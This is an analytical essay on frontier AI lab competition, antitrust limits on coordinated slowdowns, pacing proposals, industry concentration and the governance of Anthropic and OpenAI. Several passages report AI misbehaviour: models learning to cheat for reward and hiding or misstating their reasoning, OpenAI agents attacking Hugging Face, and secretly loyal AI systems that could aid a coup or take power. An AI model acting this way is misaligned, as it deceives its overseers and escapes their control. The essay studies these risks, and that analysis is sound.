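Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 judged that its models had a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

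The review was fairly light, and METR based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing. The review is evidence that Anthropic's safeguards lag behind its models' progress, but it is not evidence that competition is the reason. Still, it means that a lab with a comparatively good reputation has been relying for safety on the limits of its models' capabilities, and competition is helping to remove those limits.

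A second review suggests that Anthropic may have been late to announce that it had met its early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Almost four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met it. The company had revised the threshold's definition in April and July and admitted that it was hard to put into practice. Any delay may therefore have been an honest disagreement about measurement, although a threshold that is hard to measure would also benefit a lab that hopes to avoid expensive obligations.

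Eight outside experts graded eight companies for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. They used public documents and a survey of the companies to grade them on 35 indicators in six areas. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
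| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.98 |

The three labs with the best models also received the three best safety grades, so safety work has not obviously stopped a lab from competing. But this doesn't show that safety work helped them, because rich labs can afford more safety staff and companies score higher on the index for publishing what they do. The institute campaigns against developing superintelligence, although outside experts set the grades. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent extreme risks from the systems it hopes to build, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint that even the leader's standards are too low.

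### Technical difficulty and poor management

One way to isolate the effect of competition is to ask whether a lab with no rivals would probably have made the same mistake. Such a lab might well have made the mistake behind several of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had set up four tests incorrectly. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the real internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. It found that incident in August while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

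Some safety problems would also remain without competition because they are technically difficult. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a higher score, and according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Researchers don't yet have a reliable solution to either problem, though a monopolist could spend more time on them before training its next model.

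Management decisions can also weaken safety work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, the reason could have been pressure to release models faster, preparations for a share sale, or a disagreement about how to organise the work.

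In practice these causes overlap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that nobody was monitoring the model behind the company's most serious incident because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A monopolist could have made the same error of judgement. But monitoring on the scale OpenAI has since adopted uses about a sixth of a run's total compute, so a lab in a close race has a strong incentive to believe that a model doesn't need it.

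## Can competing labs lawfully agree to slow down?

If two labs are each willing to slow down if the other does, they need a way to coordinate. Agreeing to do so is risky under US antitrust law, which treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products much like an agreement to fix prices. A lab may lawfully slow down on its own, and Congress could order every lab to slow down. Since September 2026, the labs have wanted an option between these two, but so far they do not have one.

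### From OpenAI's charter to the employees' letter

An early example is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting a rival project that is "value-aligned" and safety-conscious. The charter suggests that this might apply once the project has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. By the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the leading lab could already be that close. But OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned, and it has never announced that one was. The promise also assumes that one project is clearly ahead, which is seldom true when the lead changes every few months.

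In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

In its June 2026 essay on self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause whenever the other developers near the frontier did, provided labs could verify one another's conduct. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics, apart from a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

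On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. *Should we pace AI self improvement* (Fist and Khan) reports that the number of signatures later passed 1,300 and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement from their official accounts.

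### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Under pacing as he defines it, training continues, but companies get time to make their models safe and outsiders can confirm that they have.

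His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Antitrust law gets in the way of the second step. Amodei acknowledged this and asked the government to mediate the labs' discussions, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

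Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded in agreement the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but he did not think OpenAI had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before it began. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Parekh notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chip sales could suffer in a slowdown, disagreed with the plan.

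President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. But by the end of November, the White House had moved toward the labs on embedded evaluators. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own. The word "advocated" suggests that the accord encouraged these steps but did not legally require them.

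### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside testing, and host embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

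His most novel proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could make the wait much longer.

A 75-day wait would delay a lab's research by less than 75 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. In 75 days with the old model, they would do what takes 50 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by 25 days. In this simple calculation, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days, where *r* is the speed of research with the new model divided by the speed with the old one. The rule would therefore slow a lab most when a new model speeds up research most, which is also when Amodei is most worried.

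Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which its staff may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research on more capable models. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

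Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy. If the 60–90 day rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. Postponing the pretraining run for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

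Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, much longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude before it loses control, and that research stops completely during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would delay the loss of control by 84 days. If researchers kept working with the previous model and *r* was 1.5, the delay would be only 28 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors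 do, and he objects that Anthropic will not adopt even the 60-day wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

The critics are right that Anthropic's measures are small. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites, so investors evidently did not expect the measures to do the company much harm. But the measures have one legal advantage, because Anthropic adopted them without any agreement with a competitor.

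### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts usually apply a rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, which means companies cannot defend them by showing they had good reasons.

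Price-fixing is the best-known example of an agreement that courts condemn without weighing its justifications, and an agreement to limit output is another. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes more expensive, just as if they had fixed the price. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead warns that a court that saw it as a limit on output would condemn it without considering safety.

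The labs could reply that a pause would slow improvements to their products, but that they would keep selling as many answers from existing models as their chips allowed. But authorities have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Unlike these technologies, which protected the public, the AI that the labs would be holding back might endanger it.

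That difference may not help the labs much in court, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, which the society argued would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not have to decide whether low bids led to dangerous work, because Congress had already judged, in passing the act, that competition serves the public. A court applying the rule of reason may not decide that competition itself is unreasonable in a particular industry.

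The case for a coordinated pause is uncomfortably similar, since it rests on the claim that competition makes labs careless. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the labs, and a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that began only when a model failed a safety test. Labs could also defend the tests themselves on narrower grounds. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common standard may help them choose, and courts often uphold product standards under the rule of reason. This is a decent argument for agreeing on a test, but a weaker one for agreeing that all labs will stop when one fails it.

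Even a good defence might not satisfy a lab's lawyers. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies have no objection. For example, if a hypothetical pause cost 30 million subscribers $1 of value a month for a year, they would lose $360 million, and a court could award them $1.08 billion.

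### Voluntary pauses, auditors and formal agreements

The most developed design for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, labs test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead's analysis, which draws on his longer paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), shows that the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit to the pause.

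| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | The labs, by promises to one another | High, because a court could treat it as illegal *per se* |

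Separate contracts with an auditor may not protect the labs, because courts can find a conspiracy when companies coordinate through an intermediary. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised price-fixing among five book publishers, even though each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. The labs would have a better defence if each contract made business sense for the lab signing it, whatever its competitors did. An outside audit, for instance, might reassure a lab's customers even if no other lab had one. A promise to stop work because a competitor's model failed a test makes much less sense unless the other labs have promised the same.

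Verification makes this problem worse. A lab that fears cheating will want a definite commitment from its rivals, notice of their failed tests, inspections, and a penalty for breaking the deal. Felstead points out that these same features prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Suppose an inspector records that Lab B stopped training on Tuesday because Lab A had stopped on Monday. The record would reassure Lab A, but anyone suing the two labs could also use it as strong evidence against them.

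Labs can reduce the legal risk by making themselves easier to observe without promising one another anything. For example, if reports from Anthropic's embedded evaluators showed that it had slowed down, OpenAI could decide to do the same. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to copy one another as long as each makes its own decision. This approach suits a 14-day wait better than a long pause, because the first lab to slow down would have no assurance that any other would follow.

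Public statements can also be unlawful. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, with using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to collude. The agency did not have to show that the rival had accepted. Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did so is much vaguer than an offer on prices, and it has an obvious safety purpose. A lawyer would still prefer that a lab announce an unconditional 14-day wait rather than offer to wait if its rivals do.

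### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying users of the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

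The complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. Stan explains that the complaint presents Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

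The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. They accept that labs may ask Congress or a government agency for regulation or an exemption, but their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies.

The main weakness of the case is that the executives could agree with Amodei's essay without agreeing to slow down. Amodei described several kinds of coordination and said some would need government support. The executives' public replies set no common speed, date or penalty. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required a complaint to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs most because it describes direct work between competitors, but they could have been exchanging safety methods without limiting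 anyone's research.

The plaintiffs would also struggle to prove that they had lost anything within six days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models during the autumn. To win damages, the subscribers would have to show that even better models would have come sooner without the alleged agreement. An injunction would be easier to get because they would need to show only a threat of harm. Anthropic's November decision to pause releases might help them, but a company may lawfully hold back its own product if it decides to alone.

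The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December. The lawsuit could discourage safety talks even if it fails. Felstead warned in June that labs might avoid useful cooperation for fear of years of litigation, even if a court would eventually have allowed the cooperation.

### The search for an exemption

Earlier in 2026, before the lawsuit, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The effort involved Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. No exemption had become law when the subscribers sued.

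The companies have since sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The waiver Amodei described in September was much narrower. A waiver for safety conversations might let labs compare test results and discuss what should count as dangerous, but they would need a broader exemption to agree on when to stop training. The administration calls the request "moat-digging", after investors' term "moat" for a lasting protection from competitors.

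The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubts that the companies are sincere, because they want safety regulation and an exemption from antitrust law at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But a company could reasonably want both a law that binds all its rivals and an exemption that lets it coordinate with them until Congress passes that law.

Even without an exemption, the antitrust agencies could help by explaining how they would treat safety agreements. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, having withdrawn their guidelines from 2000. Felstead reports that several responses asked for protection for cooperation on AI safety. In an earlier Lawfare article, he suggested that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of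 reason. New guidance would make joint testing less risky, but it would not bind the courts, the states or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of cooperation before. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit their liability to actual damages, rather than triple damages, if the project is found to violate antitrust law. A 2015 law allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Both laws cover particular activities, so they are better models for sharing safety tests than for a general slowdown.

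The Defense Production Act is a more direct route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the required procedures. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The president would first have to determine that a threat to national defence exists, and an administration that calls the labs' request an attempt to shut out competitors seems unlikely to sponsor their agreement.

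Informal government encouragement, such as the White House accord, would probably not protect a slowdown agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it, because Congress had specified a different way to obtain it. A lab can admit evaluators at the government's request without making any agreement with its rivals, but labs that agreed on a common speed limit at the government's request would still need a legal defence.

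### Would safety rules protect the leading labs?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Conservatives have made a similar complaint about regulation. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors and that people should keep his financial interest in mind.

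Regulation can favour large companies. If audits and evaluators cost every lab $100 million a year, a lab that spends $10 billion a year would see its costs rise by 1%, while a start-up that spends $100 million would see its costs double. Rules that require a developer to monitor how people use its model, or to withdraw a dangerous one, would be especially hard for open-weight developers to follow, because they cannot do either once people have downloaded the weights. Closed labs would then face less competition from the free models that now hold down their prices.

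Amodei responds to this concern by repeatedly asking for lighter burdens on developers that are not at the frontier, an article in Lawfare notes, and his November proposal covers only companies at or near it. This would protect most start-ups, but a new lab would face the obligations just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders. Phasing in the requirements, or using public money for the first audits, could make them easier for new labs to meet.

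A waiting period might weaken the leader. If the rule covers only the most capable models, the leading lab has to do without its best research tool while less advanced competitors carry on. In the example with *r* = 1.5, a rival 90 days behind could close 25 days of the gap during one 75-day wait. A complete freeze would help the leader more because every lab would keep its place.

The suspicion that labs are acting in their own interest is most persuasive when they write the rules themselves. Four labs with a broad exemption could choose a safety test that suits their own methods and makes a fifth lab's products look dangerous. They would also learn each other's commercial secrets, since discussing when a model will be ready for testing reveals roughly when its developer plans to launch it. An exemption should therefore at least exclude prices, customers and launch plans, let any qualified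 lab take part, and expire unless Congress renews it. Felstead also wants conditions that prevent labs from using safety as an excuse for ordinary collusion.

### A legal duty or permission to cooperate?

Felstead thinks a law would solve the antitrust problem more cleanly than an exemption. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, labs that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The law would also bind a lab that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Under an exemption, that lab could stay out and take the others' customers while they slowed down. An exemption would at least let willing labs write contracts with penalties for cheating, which they can't safely do now.

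Senate negotiators have drafted a bill closer to this approach. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants federal law to let states set stricter rules. Blocking a dangerous model would not limit the overall pace of AI development, but a lab could comply without consulting its competitors.

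The government slowed some releases in 2026 without any agreement between labs. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. She says officials restricted models and released them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. These episodes show that a government order can bind a lab when a private promise might not. They also show why the labs want clear procedures. In his outline, Amodei calls for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

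To slow labs by law, legislators would have to choose thresholds that still made sense after several generations of models, and an agency would need enough experts to apply them. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects its judgements to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Labs could revise a private agreement faster than legislators could amend a law, but they could also do so in their own favour.

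Congress could combine the two approaches by setting the limits in law and exempting from antitrust law only the technical discussions needed to apply them. The labs could then share inspection methods and test results that reveal dangers, while a public agency decided when a lab had to stop. This would allow the conversations Amodei asked for in September without letting the labs decide among themselves how fast to compete.

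Neither a US law nor an antitrust exemption would make Chinese labs slow down. An exemption also would not protect American labs from foreign competition law, so the European Commission could still treat a slowdown agreement as a cartel if it affected customers in Europe.

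## Would a more concentrated industry be safer?

Labs find it hard to slow down together partly because there are several of them. A government could encourage them to merge, or combine them into one project, which would make a slowdown easier to arrange. But whoever ran the remaining labs would have more power, and fewer people would be able to notice their mistakes.

### The case for fewer labs

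Every additional lab makes an agreement harder to reach and enforce. If each lab has to verify what every other lab is doing, the number of pairs that must check each other rises from 3 with three labs to 45 with ten. Each lab also needs its own team of inspectors, and few people can judge a frontier training run. In Gan's model of the race, the chance of catastrophe also falls when there are fewer labs.

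A leading lab with no close rival can stop to fix a problem. Merging the American labs would remove the leader's closest rivals, but the Chinese labs would remain. Judging by public models, the merged lab could stop for about three months before they caught up, or longer if the American labs' private models are further ahead.

Having fewer labs also means there are fewer places to steal a model from. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 10% chance each year of stealing the best model from any one lab. If three labs have equally good models and the attempts are independent, the service has a 27% chance of stealing at least one. With a single lab the chance is 10%, though it could be higher if the service puts all its effort into that lab.

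### The case for several labs

One lab's mistake may go unnoticed if nobody else can build a similar model. Suppose each lab has a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw that all models of a certain capability share. If three labs test independently instead of one, the chance that nobody finds the flaw falls from 20% to 0.8%, but the chance that at least one lab overlooks it and goes ahead rises from 20% to 49%. Having several labs is therefore safer only if the ones that find the flaw can warn or stop the others.

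Labs sometimes check one another, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. A careful lab can also help the others by publishing an effective safety method or convincing evidence of a danger. The 0.8% figure is too optimistic, though, because labs use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they may well overlook the same flaws.

*Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) attributes huge progress in reliability to the replacement of telephone monopolies by multiple networks. The comparison suits AI outages. When export controls made Anthropic suspend its best models for several weeks, customers could use another lab's. But it is a poor comparison for a model that escapes control, because that one failure could harm everyone, no matter how many other models were safe.

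Outsiders would also learn less from a single lab. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) warns that researchers without industrial amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. With several labs, they can at least compare what each publishes. Marciniak sees the greatest risk to people's rights when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. He does not think concentration is wrong in itself.

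### How AI could help a small group seize power

Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for this cooperation once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

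They describe three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** An institution's leaders could replace staff who might object with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and the loyalty might be hard to detect. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to gain power until a coup became possible.

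Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider.

Competition helps most by preventing one group from having exclusive access to the most capable AI. If three labs have comparable systems, people resisting a coup by one lab's leaders can use the other two labs' systems. But having more labs also means that more leaders might attempt a coup, and that there are more places where someone could build a secretly loyal AI system. A head of state seeking AI for a coup might need only one lab willing to supply it. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the US defence department after Anthropic had refused the department's terms, which suggests that one lab's refusal may achieve little.

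A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the LessWrong forum adds that a coup attempt could help a misaligned AI take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, measures against coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

The argument is a forecast with no close precedent, but some people who run labs take it seriously. In June, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "surprise seizure of power" and named companies as well as governments among the possible culprits, citing the East India Company. He wants courts and legislators to oversee fully autonomous weapons, and a ban on using these weapons inside the United States.

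### Should the West have a single AGI project?

Some proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI" would combine Western work on AGI, probably under the US government. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in December 2024 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their analysis depends on three effects of combining the work.

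**The race with China.** A single project would end the race between Western labs, and pooling their chips might increase their lead over China. But China might speed up in response, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson add that if the government justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder, even with a bigger lead.

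It is also unclear how fast a merged project would go. The formula Tadepalli used implies that tripling both research labour and compute would triple the rate of software progress. But the formula doesn't account for bad management, and a government project might be run worse than the best of several companies. Slower progress would shrink the lead over China, although people who mainly want AI to slow down might welcome it.

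The security argument for concentration is that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But the government could also help protect several labs, and a national project might provoke larger attacks earlier. Nobody has tested whether a government could protect three or four companies as well as it would protect its own project.

**Power.** Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging would leave no other Western AGI project to check the merged one, give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, and tie the technology more closely to the US government. Supporters of merging can reply that a public project could have formal checks that a company lacks, and that a few private labs may end up with enormous power even without a merger.

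Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether one merged project or several separate ones would be better. They tentatively guess that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power, and they think improving whichever arrangement exists is more useful than pushing for a merger. Another reason for caution is that a government could merge the labs later but would struggle to break up a project that had already pulled far ahead. But *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

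An international project might reduce the danger of one government controlling AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a project led by a coalition of democracies if the first organisation to build AGI could become something like a world government. The project would have fixed voting shares and an agreed end date, and countries outside it would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

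One possible model, which Forethought has also discussed, is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. It ran as shared commercial infrastructure, with votes weighted by investment, and its members later replaced the interim rules with permanent ones. The United States was willing to share control of an important technology while keeping the largest vote. But satellites gave no member the means to overpower the others, so sharing them was much easier than sharing AGI would be.

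### Who controls Anthropic?

If a few labs hold this much power, it matters who can overrule the people running them. Anthropic has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
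| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders can therefore win any general shareholder vote if they agree, and they choose the other three directors. If most of them can't agree, the Class F votes follow the public's. The Class F votes end once fewer than three founders have been in their joint company for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), whose figures imply that together they own roughly a tenth of the company.

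*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares alongside the public offering.

The trust has the strongest formal power to change Anthropic's course, because its four directors could outvote the other three and replace the chief executive. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can't order the company to stop a training run. They would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace those directors, and the run might finish before they succeeded.

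The trust's majority has also been incomplete. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust and the shareholders had each chosen three of the remaining six directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have overruled him then without support from at least one of the shareholders' choices.

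Outsiders cannot fully judge how secure the trust is because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. In June, before the share sale, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the safeguard. loops found no way in the charter then in force for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished agreement. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report in German, adds that the trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed.

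The trustees are independent of investors but not necessarily specialists in dangerous AI. The four current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but considers it a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This judgement may be unfair to people with long experience of public institutions, though they would still depend on others to tell them when a model was dangerous.

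### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the commercial corporation but can appoint and remove all its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an agreement with California's attorney general protects this power. The agreement also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

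That is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. But the committee has to choose to use it, because OpenAI's policy normally leaves the release decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard there not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the corporation's meetings without a vote.

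The power to halt releases also may not stop dangerous uses inside the lab, such as speeding up research with an unreleased model. The foundation could replace the directors if they ignored its concerns about internal use, but that would take longer than halting a release.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he soon returned under pressure from employees and investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. A board that stopped a valuable model could face the same pressure. Legal control is therefore most effective when employees would support the people using it.

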